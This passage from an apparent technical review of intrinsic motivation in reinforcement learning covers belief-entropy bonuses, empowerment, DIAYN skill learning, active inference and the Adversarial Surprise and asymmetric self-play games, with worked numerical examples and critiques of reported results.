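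Rhinehart and colleagues call their treatment of this connection informal. They suggest a formal version might show which environments lead such an agent to useful behaviour. They also want to know where the agent would be unsafe to use, such as around living things it might trap.

### Later work on beliefs

Several later methods reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty without requiring it to stop anything. *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty* (2024) describes an agent that chooses how to use its sensors to learn which state a system started in. The agent minimizes $H(S_0\mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the initial state $S_0$ given all the observations $Y$. It can't change the initial state, which is in the past, so it can reduce this uncertainty only by gathering better evidence.

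*Smoother Entropy for Active State Trajectory Estimation and Obfuscation in POMDPs* (2021) applies the same idea to the hidden state's whole path during an episode. An agent that minimizes uncertainty about this path tracks the system well, while one that maximizes it conceals the path from an observer. The paper shows that standard methods for planning with beliefs can solve both problems approximately, with a known limit on the error.

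In *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025), the agent maximizes its chance of completing a task while minimizing its uncertainty about whether it has succeeded. If the best policy succeeds half the time, an agent that learned nothing from its observations would have 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome. The active-perception agent has more evidence about whether it succeeded.

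Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's active-inference agents stayed mostly around one food source. They could keep collecting information there because the sources fill and empty at random. An agent learns whether a source holds food only by standing on it, so it remains uncertain about the other one.

*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), whose agents play a series of matches, uses a reward that is harder to collect repeatedly. The bonus in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) is the drop in belief entropy from one step to the next. For the hidden parameters of the game, with a fixed weight, the bonuses within a match add up to

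$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[H(q_{t-1})-H(q_t)\big]=H(q_0)-H(q_T).$$

The agent cannot increase this total by becoming uncertain and then resolving that uncertainty, because the penalty for becoming uncertain cancels the later reward. The weight of the bonus also shrinks from match to match, so the agent learns early and uses the knowledge later.

Agents that seek variety have the opposite loophole to hiding, because they can vary what they observe without exploring. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot that should search a whole area but could vary its observations just by turning its camera. The paper replaces observation entropy with the entropy of states sampled from the robot's beliefs. This creates another way to cheat, which the paper calls the hallucination problem. Suppose an agent stands still in one corner of a four-cell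 room and has no idea where it is. It believes every cell is equally likely, so the states sampled from its belief have about 2 bits of entropy even though it never moves.

Their remedy is a penalty for belief entropy. If $\tilde J(\pi)$ is the entropy of the believed states under policy $\pi$, the agent maximizes

$$\tilde J(\pi)-\rho\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H(b_t)\Big],$$

where $b_t$ is the belief at step $t$ and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. They tested this in small grid worlds where the agent's readings were noisy or revealed only which room, or which half of the grid, it was in. Over 16 runs per setting, they report that the penalized agents learned faster or reached a higher true state entropy than the unpenalized ones. They were also less sensitive to errors that the researchers added to the beliefs. This penalty acts on the same quantity as the IC2 bonus, but in the opposite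 direction, so an IC2 agent has the incentive to stay uncertain that Zamboni and colleagues set out to remove.

Total entropy can also be too crude a summary of what an agent knows. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) concerns beliefs stored as a weighted collection of guesses. A belief with one broad peak and a belief with two separate peaks can have a similar average and spread but call for different actions. For example, if an enemy is behind one of two doors, the agent should check a door rather than aim at the wall between them. The designer of such an agent can penalize its overall uncertainty or something more specific, such as the probability that it is in danger.

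An agent can do well on all of these measures and still be confidently wrong. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) studies language-model agents that ask questions to solve a problem. It compares the agent's belief with the one that exact Bayesian reasoning would give, because the agent's own way of updating may be wrong. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) scores a belief by the probability it gives to the true answer. In the two-position example, the correct fixed belief would score 1, the 50/50 belief 0.5 and the wrong fixed belief 0. But this score requires knowing the true answer, so an agent without a task cannot compute it from its own experience.

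## Empowerment: many possible outcomes, each predictable from the action

An agent can have accurate beliefs and still be unable to change anything. Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will later observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as a drive for agents without a task. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do.

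Suppose an agent in state $s$ picks an action $A$ with probabilities $p(a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $S'$. The agent's empowerment is the largest mutual information it can create between the two:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big].$$

The entropy $H(S'\mid s)$ measures the variety of next states for an observer who does not know the agent's action. The conditional entropy $H(S'\mid A,s)$ measures the surprise that remains once the observer knows the action. Empowerment is therefore high when the agent's actions lead to many different states and each action has a predictable result.

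### Four rooms with four buttons

Suppose each of four rooms has four buttons. In a reliable hub, each button leads to a different one of four states. In a noisy room, every button leads to one of the four states at random. In a closet, no button does anything. In a slippery hub, each button leads to its own state 70 percent of the time and to each of the other three 10 percent of the time. For an agent that presses the buttons equally often, which is the best choice here, the numbers in bits are:

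| Room | Variety, $H(S'\mid s)$ | Remaining surprise, $H(S'\mid A,s)$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable hub | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Noisy room | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Closet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slippery hub | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

Empowerment is higher in the reliable hub than in the noisy room or the closet because it subtracts the unpredictability of each action's result from the variety of next states. An agent that maximizes only variety has no reason to prefer the hub to the noisy room, and one that maximizes only predictability has no reason to prefer it to the closet.

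A SMiRL agent would choose either the closet or the reliable hub, because it could keep its surprise at zero in both. In the hub, it would have to press the same one of the four buttons every time and give up the other three.

### Conditioning on the action

The remaining-surprise term in empowerment penalizes only the variety that the agent's choices do not explain. This differs from surprise minimization in SMiRL, which lowers the unconditional entropy of the agent's states and so also penalizes variety that comes from the agent's own choices.

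This is why empowerment can combine the two drives, whereas SMiRL's reward and a state-entropy reward cancel if they have equal weights and use the same model of the states. If the familiarity reward conditions on the action, the sum of the two rewards is

$$-\log p(s'\mid s)+\log p(s'\mid s,a)=\log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s)}.$$

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this ratio as a reward at each step. In the slippery hub, the reward is $\log_2(0.7/0.25)$, or 1.49 bits, when a button works and −1.32 bits when there is a slip, for an average of 0.64 bits.

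The remaining surprise for each action is also the surrogate that Jarne Ornia and colleagues used to make robots predictable.

Conditioning on the action also deals with the noisy-TV problem, at least in theory. A television that shows one of 16 random pictures adds 4 bits to the variety and 4 bits to the remaining surprise, so it adds nothing to empowerment. A remote control that reliably selects any of the 16 pictures could add 4 bits.

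Remaining surprise can itself have two causes. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that the expected surprise of an ideal predictor equals the information the agent gains about how its environment works, plus irreducible noise. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, their result and the split above together give

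$$H(S')=I(A;S')+I(\theta;S'\mid A)+H(S'\mid A,\theta),$$

where every term also depends on the agent's history so far. Suppose that at each step an agent sets a lamp on or off with equal probability, looks at a card that is either red or black, and watches a coin toss. The first step has 3 bits of surprise, one from each source. From the second step on, the agent knows the card's colour, so only the lamp and the coin contribute.

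The drives differ in which of these sources they count:

| Drive | The agent's own choices | Facts it can still learn | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| State novelty | Rewards | Rewards | Rewards |
| Prediction error | Ignores | Rewards | Rewards |
| SMiRL | Penalizes | Penalizes | Penalizes |
| Information gain | Ignores | Rewards | Ignores |
| Action–state mutual information | Rewards | Ignores | Ignores |

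Empowerment therefore gives an agent no direct reason to explore. An agent that already has many options may have little incentive to learn about the rest of the world. Salge and colleagues accept this and describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

### Having options and using them

Empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting, so it measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. An agent that always presses the same button in the reliable hub creates no mutual information, but it still has 2 bits of empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls the information created by the agent's actual policy "on-policy empowerment", which can never exceed empowerment itself. An agent rewarded for on-policy empowerment has to keep using its options, while one rewarded for empowerment only has to keep them available.

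An empowerment-driven agent usually picks the action whose possible next states have the highest average empowerment. Suppose one door leads to the reliable hub or the closet with equal probability, and another always leads to the slippery hub. The average is 1 bit for the first door and 0.64 bits for the second, so the agent picks the first, even if it could never leave the closet. To account for the harm of being trapped, it would have to consider more than the next state.

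To find the maximum, researchers often use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes for a known model of the environment:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. For each action, compute the KL divergence of its outcomes from the outcomes of the current mixture. This measures how distinctive the action is.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of that number of bits, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
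4. Repeat until the probabilities settle. The average distinctiveness is then the empowerment.

Suppose two buttons both turn a light on and a third turns it off. If all three are equally likely to be pressed, the first two each have a distinctiveness of 0.58 bits and the third has 1.58, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. One round changes the probabilities to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which raises the mutual information to its maximum of 1 bit, the same maximum as without the duplicate button.

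Adding an unreliable button does not reduce empowerment either. If the reliable hub had a fifth button with a random result, pressing all five equally often would give 1.6 bits of mutual information, but the algorithm would drive the fifth button's probability toward zero and return 2 bits.

This makes empowerment closer to what Touchette and Lloyd call controllability than to the entropy a controller removes. An agent that can only reset a bit to 0 has no empowerment, but one that knows the bit's value and can keep or flip it has 1 bit of empowerment.

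### Skills in place of single actions

The same split appears in methods that teach an agent a set of skills without a task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call their method DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill number $Z$ at random and acts on it until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from each state the agent visits. The agent's reward is

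$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z),$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. With four equally likely skills, a state that identifies the skill with certainty earns 2 bits, and a state that all four visit equally often earns nothing.

On average, this reward is a lower bound on $I(S;Z)=H(S)-H(S\mid Z)$, and the two are equal if the discriminator is perfect. The skills should cover many states together, with each skill keeping to its own states. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this mutual information as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

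SMiRL with a novelty bonus also encourages variety across episodes and steadiness within each one. But that variety can come from any source, including the agent being placed in a different room each time, whereas DIAYN rewards variety only if it depends on the skill the agent has drawn.

DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. Suppose a house has eight rooms and the agent has four skills. If each skill stays in a room of its own, $I(S;Z)$ is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each skill wanders evenly between two rooms of its own, it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The mutual information is the same, but the reward for random actions favours wandering. In grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills and has each skill visit its share uniformly. Each skill therefore covers as many states as it can while remaining distinguishable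 from the others, which is very different from SMiRL's aim of keeping the agent's states predictable.

With this reward, a simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. On several standard control problems, some of the skills solved the task although the agent never received the task's reward. But the reward does not favour running over falling, as long as the discriminator can tell them apart. Eysenbach and colleagues note that even a slight difference can make two skills distinguishable.

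DIAYN gives every skill the same probability, whereas empowerment takes a maximum over the skill probabilities. An earlier method that learned the probabilities soon drew only a few skills, because those it drew most often also got the most practice. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) therefore distinguishes between "potential" empowerment, the maximum in the original definition, and "effective" empowerment, which is what a particular set of skills achieves from a given starting state. It argues that methods like DIAYN maximize only the effective kind.

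### Sensors and horizons

In the original definition, $S'$ is what the agent senses, so empowerment excludes any influence the agent cannot detect. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid that has a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, every square has the same empowerment. If it can also sense the box, empowerment is highest near the box, because different routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. If the box cannot move, it lowers empowerment by blocking the agent's path, whether or not the agent can sense it.

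*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses an explicit matrix to select which parts of the future state count toward empowerment. A designer can therefore direct an agent toward one kind of control without giving it a task, so the drive is less universal than it first appears.

Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. Researchers usually replace the single action with a sequence of $n$ actions and measure its effect on the state afterwards. Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach with those $n$ actions. Salge and colleagues report five-step empowerment between 3.46 and 5.52 bits in a 10-by-10 maze with five possible actions. This means the agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where it starts, and it tends to reach the most from central squares.

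An agent with too short a horizon misses constraints. In the middle of a locked three-by-three cell, it has the same one-step empowerment as in an open field, 2.32 bits. Over five steps, it can reach nine squares in the cell (3.17 bits) and 61 in the field (5.93 bits). An agent with too long a horizon can't tell good positions from bad ones. Over 100 steps, it can reach every square in the maze from anywhere, so every position scores 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

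Most of this work assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, which can understate what it could do with feedback. Suppose a bit is set at random and the agent can then keep or flip it. An agent that must decide beforehand has no control over the bit's final value, but one that sees the bit first has 1 bit of empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version for agents that watch the state as they act. It measures how much the actions so far reveal about each new state, given the states before it, and adds this up over all steps.

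### The cost of estimating it

Longer horizons quickly require much more computation. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) used a five-step horizon to keep its calculations manageable in a small world of four rooms, where the agent had up to nine actions. Empowerment also requires a separate maximization for each state. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote computed empowerment for agents with a limited view, they had to solve this problem for every combination of state and belief.

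Empowerment is even harder to compute when states and actions are continuous. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that no general algorithm exists for this case, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judges the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with random sampling too slow for a robot to use while acting.

Researchers have several ways around this, each with a drawback. Salge and colleagues describe a method that extends only the most distinctive short sequences and discards the rest. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the effect of actions as approximately linear, with bell-curve noise. This makes the calculation much faster but can be inaccurate for sharp changes such as a collision.

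Researchers can also estimate empowerment from recorded behaviour. Three of the four comparison methods in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) measure how much information the recorded actions give about later states. If the recorded agent always took the same action in some state, this estimate is zero there, however many options the state offers. Poor results from an empowerment agent, such as the baseline in the IC2 experiments, may therefore be due to the estimate rather than the drive.

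### One procedure for several drives

Empowerment, curiosity and free energy use similar pieces of mathematics, and several researchers have tried to put them in one framework. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, make the more modest proposal, which is that the drives can share the same machinery. They separate three jobs that active inference usually combines:

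1. From its past observations and actions, the agent works out what each possible plan would probably lead to.
2. An intrinsic motivation turns those predictions into a score for each plan.
3. The agent chooses a plan at random, with higher probabilities for better scores.

Changing only the scoring rule is enough to replace expected free energy with empowerment, or with knowledge seeking, which rewards information gain. Another option is predictive information, the mutual information between past and future observations. Like empowerment, it equals variety minus unpredictability, but it conditions on the past rather than on the action. An agent that a conveyor belt carries round four rooms has 2 bits of predictive information between one room and the next, but no empowerment, because its actions don't affect which room it reaches.

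Biehl and colleagues do not claim that these drives produce the same behaviour. They mostly leave out the part of expected free energy that encodes preferences, on which Friston's answer to the dark-room objection depends. Their shared procedure assumes that the agent has a model of its environment and can predict the results of its plans over a limited horizon. They could not find a model in which ordinary Bayesian updating would produce active inference directly, so they built the rule for choosing plans into the model.

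### One principle for several drives

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, makes the stronger claim that several drives are variations on one principle, which is to maximize variety within some constraint. For empowerment, the constraint is that outcomes depend predictably on actions, and for active inference, it is that observations fit the agent's model of what it should experience.

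Kiefer recognizes the apparent conflict between seeking varied observations and seeking unsurprising ones. He answers that an agent usually keeps its model fixed while planning, so it can seek variety within the limits the model sets. This works for an animal with fixed expectations, but a SMiRL agent's model changes during the episode, and the agent can make its observations more probable by narrowing their range.

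He also cites a claim by Friston and co-authors that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky, meaning they fit the agent's preferences equally well. In the four rooms, the two seem further apart. If the agent sees its new state clearly, its expected information gain from pressing a button is 0 bits in the reliable hub and 2 in the noisy room, so an agent that only wanted this information would choose the noisy room. This gain equals the remaining surprise, which empowerment subtracts.

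Part of Kiefer's derivation depends on a formula that seems mistaken. It subtracts the uncertainty about observations, given the plan, from the variety of plans instead of from the variety of observations. By that formula, an agent pressing four useless buttons at random in the closet would have 2 − 0 = 2 bits of empowerment. The general comparison between the drives still holds, but the formula does not show that minimizing free energy and maximizing empowerment are equivalent.

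Kiefer's third drive is the maximum occupancy principle, from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space*. An agent following it seeks the greatest variety of future actions and states, with a reward at each step of

$$\alpha H(A\mid s)+\beta H(S'\mid s,a).$$

A positive $\beta$ rewards unpredictable results, and a negative one penalizes them. Kiefer describes the negative-$\beta$ version as an approximation to empowerment, but this version also counts the closet's useless buttons as options.

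Agents that follow the principle avoid death because the simulations treat death as a state in which nothing varies. Kiefer objects that the physical breakdown of a body increases entropy, so death should attract an agent that maximizes entropy of every kind. Survival follows from the principle only after someone decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, and which variety counts as the agent's own.

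A 2026 paper on measuring agency in AI systems, also titled *Active inference*, connects the drives through learning. It distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on the real environment, from subjective empowerment, which the agent computes from its own model. If the buttons in the reliable hub have no labels, an agent that has never pressed them may consider every result equally likely for each button. Its subjective empowerment is then 0, although its objective empowerment is 2 bits. As it tries the buttons, its subjective empowerment rises toward 2 bits.

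The paper reports that an agent that minimizes free energy raises its subjective empowerment by exploring, and concludes that designers need not add empowerment as a separate goal. But learning which button does what creates no new options. An agent's subjective empowerment would fall if it explored a room it had wrongly believed to be reliable. If the agent's preferences favour the closet, it may go there once it has finished learning.

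Furutanpey and Dustdar connect curiosity and steadiness without using empowerment. Active inference derives curiosity from the long-run aim of avoiding surprise, whereas they start with a reward for information about how the environment works, minus a penalty for noisy transitions. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, only the penalty remains, so it avoids unpredictable places. In the four rooms, this agent would avoid the noisy room and the slippery hub, but it would have no reason to prefer the reliable hub to the closet.

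## Adversarial Surprise: one policy raises entropy and another lowers it

Empowerment combines variety and predictability in one score, but that score is hard to compute when an agent learns from images. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a separate policy for each drive. The policies, Explore and Control, take turns moving the same agent. Control receives SMiRL's reward for familiar observations, and Explore receives more reward the more surprise Control then encounters. The two rewards would cancel if a single policy received both, but each policy learns only from its own.

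### One round of the game

1. Explore moves the agent for a fixed number of steps, 32 in the grid-world experiments. It earns nothing for what it sees itself.
2. Control takes over wherever Explore has left the agent. The first half of its turn does not count, which gives it time to leave a noisy area or find a switch.
3. In the second half, Control earns $\log p_\theta(o)$ for each observation $o$. The density model $p_\theta$ covers only what Control has seen during earlier scored steps, and each new observation joins that record.
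4. Explore receives Control's total with the opposite sign, as a reward for the last step of its own turn.
5. The next round begins wherever Control has left the agent.

If Control's turn starts at step $t_C$ and lasts $k$ steps, the objective, leaving aside the unscored first half, is

$$\max_{\pi^E}\ \min_{\pi^C}\ -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=t_C}^{t_C+k}\log p_\theta(o_t)\Big].$$

The sum, including its minus sign, is Control's total surprise. Within a round, Explore affects this surprise only through the state in which it hands over to Control.

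Suppose 16 steps of Control's turn count. If Control spends them in a familiar room where each observation has a probability of 0.9, its total surprise is 2.4 bits. If it spends them stuck among flashing lights that show one of 16 equally likely pictures at each step, the total is 64 bits. Because only Control's steps count, Explore gains nothing by watching a television itself. It has to find noise that Control cannot escape or switch off in time. Explore also earns a small reward for leaving Control in an unfamiliar quiet room, because Control's first observations there are improbable.

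### Separating places from noise

To analyse the game, Fickinger and colleagues split the entropy of observations into two parts. They assume that each observation can come from only one state, so a single glance would tell an ideal observer where the agent is. In the identity from the section on IC2 that links the entropies of states and observations, the term $H(s\mid o)$ is then zero. If $d(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$, this leaves

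$$H(o)=H(d)+\sum_s d(s)\,H(o\mid s).$$

The first part is state entropy, the variety of states the agent visits. The second is average emission entropy, the noise in the observations each state produces. If several states can produce the same observation, $H(o)$ is smaller than the sum of the two.

An agent that maximizes observation entropy can increase either part. Let $h(s)$ be the emission entropy of state $s$, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). At the optimum, moving a little time from one state to another cannot raise the total, so $h(s)-\ln d(s)$ must be the same for every state. An agent free to divide its time as it likes therefore visits states in proportion to the exponential of their noise:

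$$d(s)=\frac{e^{h(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{h(s')}}.$$

Suppose a building has three silent rooms and one with 3 nats of noise, the entropy of about 20 equally likely pictures. An agent that maximizes observation entropy spends $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or 87 percent, of its time in the noisy room. Fickinger and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the noise in one state far exceeds the logarithm of the number of states, and the agent practically never leaves that state. An agent that minimizes observation entropy settles in one of the quietest states, which is the dark-room problem.

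A designer who knows how noisy each state is does not need a second policy. Zamboni and colleagues subtract the emission entropy from the agent's score, which in this building would reward the agent for dividing its time equally among the four rooms. They argue that a robot's designer may well know how reliable its sensors are. Adversarial Surprise does not need this knowledge, because Control learns from experience to escape the noise.

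### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every state lies within $T$ steps of some state that the agent visits, where $T$ is the length of Control's turn. They call a state a dark room if no other state has less noise. A room whose lights Control has switched off can therefore count as one. Besides the rule that each observation comes from only one state, they assume that:

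- every state has a dark room within $T$ steps, there and back
- from every state, Control can be certain of reaching some dark room in exactly $T$ steps
- if Control can reach a dark room from some state within $T$ steps, it can also return within $T$ steps.

Under these assumptions, Control always ends its turn in a dark room, so the noise part of the entropy is constant. Explore can raise the total only by varying which dark room Control ends in. Suppose some state were more than $T$ steps from every dark room where Control ends its turns. If Explore occasionally handed over in that state, Control would have to end in a dark room it otherwise never visits. The entropy would rise, so Explore's original strategy was not its best.

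The assumption that the agent can reach the dark room in exactly $T$ steps with certainty is strong. An agent that can stand still may arrive early and wait, but one that has to keep moving may pass through the room too soon. Requiring certainty also rules out a slippery floor on which any step can fail. The theorem allows noisy observations but very little randomness in the agent's movements.

Without this assumption, the noisy-TV problem can return. Suppose Explore has time to go anywhere in the four-room building, but Control's turn is too short for it to leave its starting room. Explore then decides which room Control sees, so it faces the same problem as an agent that maximizes observation entropy. Its best plan is to end its turn in the noisy room 87 percent of the time.

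Covering the world to within $T$ steps is also weaker than visiting every state. If a turn is long enough to cross the whole building and return to any point in it, visiting a single dark room is enough to satisfy the theorem. Control's objective favors using the same room every time, since that room is the most familiar. Lengthening the turns makes the theorem's assumptions easier to meet but weakens its guarantee.

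### An older game with a stronger guarantee

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had already made two policies compete for control of one agent. In their game, a policy called Alice changes something in $t_A$ steps and then stops. A policy called Bob has to undo the change, or repeat it from the original starting point, which takes $t_B$ steps. The rewards are

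$$R_A=c\,\max(0,\,t_B-t_A),\qquad R_B=-c\,t_B,$$

where $c$ is a scaling factor. If Alice spends 5 steps on a task that takes Bob 12, Alice earns $7c$. Alice does best with tasks that are quick to set but slow for Bob to complete.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that if training settles at a point where neither policy can improve while the other stays the same, Bob can get from any state to any other by the shortest route. At that point Alice gets no reward, because if Bob were slower than Alice at a task Alice sets, Bob could still improve. If Bob were slow at a task Alice never sets, Alice could gain reward by setting it. The argument requires a finite number of states, predictable transitions, and a world that the agent can restore or restart. Under those conditions, Bob can reach any chosen state, whereas the theorem for Adversarial Surprise guarantees only that the agent passes near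 every state.

An illustration of the game used a corridor of 25 cells, with 10 training runs per method. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because this Alice never set long journeys. When Alice also learned, the tasks grew harder as Bob improved, and Bob eventually did as well as an agent with a tuned novelty bonus.

In this game, Alice can get reward from noise without teaching Bob anything. When the agent sees only part of the world, Bob has to reproduce an observation, and if he fails, $t_B$ is all the time left in the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and Alice stops after one step, in front of a screen of random pictures. Bob cannot reproduce the picture, so $t_B$ is 49 and Alice's reward is $48c$. In Adversarial Surprise, Explore gets reward from the same screen only until Control learns to leave it or turn it off.

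However, Alice loses reward for every step it takes, which keeps its tasks simple. Explore has no such penalty, so it has an incentive to end its turn in the worst state it can reach, even if Control can do nothing there. If all of Control's actions lead to the same surprise, Control cannot learn which are better. The length of Explore's turn is the only direct limit on how difficult it can make the game.

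### Rooms with flashing lights

Fickinger and colleagues tested coverage in randomly generated buildings where some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. The agent saw only a small area around itself and could open doors and flip switches that stopped the lights. Each episode had two rounds, totalling 128 steps. The baselines were SMiRL, asymmetric self-play and random network distillation (RND), the novelty bonus that Berseth and colleagues had also used.

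Adversarial Surprise visited more rooms than all three, both within an episode and over all of training. The paper presents these results as curves, not as a table of scores. RND lingered at the lights, SMiRL stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall, and Alice set Bob random views to reproduce. These failures are to be expected, though the researchers designed the buildings to contain both noise and dark rooms. The buildings probably also violate the theorem's condition on observations, since an agent facing a bare wall sees much the same thing in any room.

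Visiting a room doesn't show that the agent can control anything in it, so Fickinger and colleagues also counted how often each agent flipped a switch to stop the lights. The RND and asymmetric self-play agents never learned to do it. In asymmetric self-play, steady lights would have made Bob's task easier and so reduced Alice's reward. The SMiRL and Adversarial Surprise agents used the switches about equally often.

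Adversarial Surprise overtook SMiRL when the researchers cleared its record of familiar observations after every round instead of every episode. They suggest that this removes the agent's incentive to return to familiar places and strengthens its incentive to calm the place where it is. But it probably also weakens Explore's incentive to look for new quiet rooms. After each reset, Control can adapt to any quiet room equally easily, so a new one causes no extra surprise. The gain in control may therefore come with a loss of coverage.

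### How Control learned to lock the door

An experiment in a smaller building, with one noisy room and one dark room, shows how competition changes what the agent learns. The agent starts in the noisy room with the door open, and the door's position varies between episodes. The Control policy acts for 32 steps, then the Explore policy for 32, then Control for another 32.

After a period of random behaviour, Control learned to find the door and go into the dark room. Explore then learned to go back to the noisy room and stop at the point farthest from the door, which left Control too little time to reach the dark room before its surprise began to count. Control responded by closing the door during its first turn and locking the agent in the dark room, which made it harder for Explore to get back to the lights.

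A SMiRL agent can also learn to go into the dark room, but once inside it has little reason to close the door. The Control policy benefited from closing it because the Explore policy was about to take over. The disturbance is Explore's behaviour, and Control reduces it by restricting what Explore can do.

The researchers built the experiment around this possibility, supplying the door, the refuge and an opponent rewarded for disturbing Control. Even so, Control was rewarded only for familiar observations, and that was enough to teach it to prepare for interference a full turn in advance.

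The learning curves show two fairly sudden changes, first from random behaviour to finding the dark room, then to locking the door. Fickinger and colleagues take this as evidence that competition produces a curriculum of increasingly complex skills. The experiment covers only two skills in a two-room world, so it gives little idea of how far such a curriculum would go.

### Playing Atari and Doom without the score

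Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents on four Atari games without giving them the score, then used the score to judge what they had learned. Explore's turns lasted 64 steps and Control's 128. The researchers expected the combination of the two policies to suit these games because making progress requires exploration, while losing a life sends the player back to the start without warning.

Adversarial Surprise did better than the baselines across the games. SMiRL also performed well in Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road and can keep observations predictable largely by avoiding the cars. In Assault, Berzerk and Space Invaders, SMiRL tended to hide from enemies and scored poorly. RND often started well but declined as its novelty bonus shrank.

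Berzerk is stable and Assault is unstable, according to the entropy gap that Berseth and colleagues measured. Adversarial Surprise succeeds in both, which suggests that a designer can use it without knowing in advance which kind of environment the agent will face.

In Doom's TakeCover scenario, the agent learned to keep moving while avoiding fireballs. It outscored all three baselines, including SMiRL, although Berseth and colleagues had found that SMiRL can learn to dodge fireballs without an opponent.

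The researchers trained each method six times and compared only the best three runs, which they describe as a measure of best-case performance. This favours methods whose results vary widely between runs, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear. The survival explanation is also incomplete, because the researchers cleared the record of familiar observations after every lost life. Control then had no earlier observations to make the restart surprising, so dying should have carried little penalty.

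### Is the competition unstable?

Hugessen and colleagues write that the adversarial approach is "susceptible to unstable training dynamics". Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, also call such training challenging. Both groups propose methods without an opponent, but neither gives direct evidence that Adversarial Surprise is unstable. Hugessen and colleagues did not use it as a baseline, and Zhao and colleagues cite a paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates data and another tries to distinguish it from real data.

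The concern is still reasonable, because each policy learns against an opponent that keeps changing, so a skill can stop working soon after the agent acquires it. The contest can also become one-sided. If Control always gets back to a familiar room in time, Explore earns about the same reward wherever its turn ends and has little to learn from.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues faced a similar criticism when another group called their game inherently unstable. They replied that the other group's analysis depended on Bob's policy changing suddenly relative to Alice's, which they considered unlikely in practice.

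Zhao and colleagues independently tested Adversarial Surprise on a benchmark with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, each with four tasks. Agents first practised for 2 million steps without a task, then trained for 100,000 steps on each task's reward. Explore and Control each had 2 million steps of practice, so Adversarial Surprise had twice as much practice as the other methods. The table averages the scores over each robot's four tasks, with 12 training runs per task. For Adversarial Surprise, it shows the result of whichever policy did better. ICM is the bonus for transitions that the agent fails to predict.

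| Method | Walker, before task training | Four-legged robot, before | Walker, after | Four-legged robot, after | Arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Surprise | 56 | 179 | 579 | 420 | 141 |
| RND | 228 | 457 | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| ICM | 85 | 207 | 499 | 311 | 97 |

Before task training, Adversarial Surprise was far behind RND and somewhat behind ICM. Afterwards it was slightly ahead of RND on the walker, clearly ahead on the arm, and well behind on the four-legged robot.

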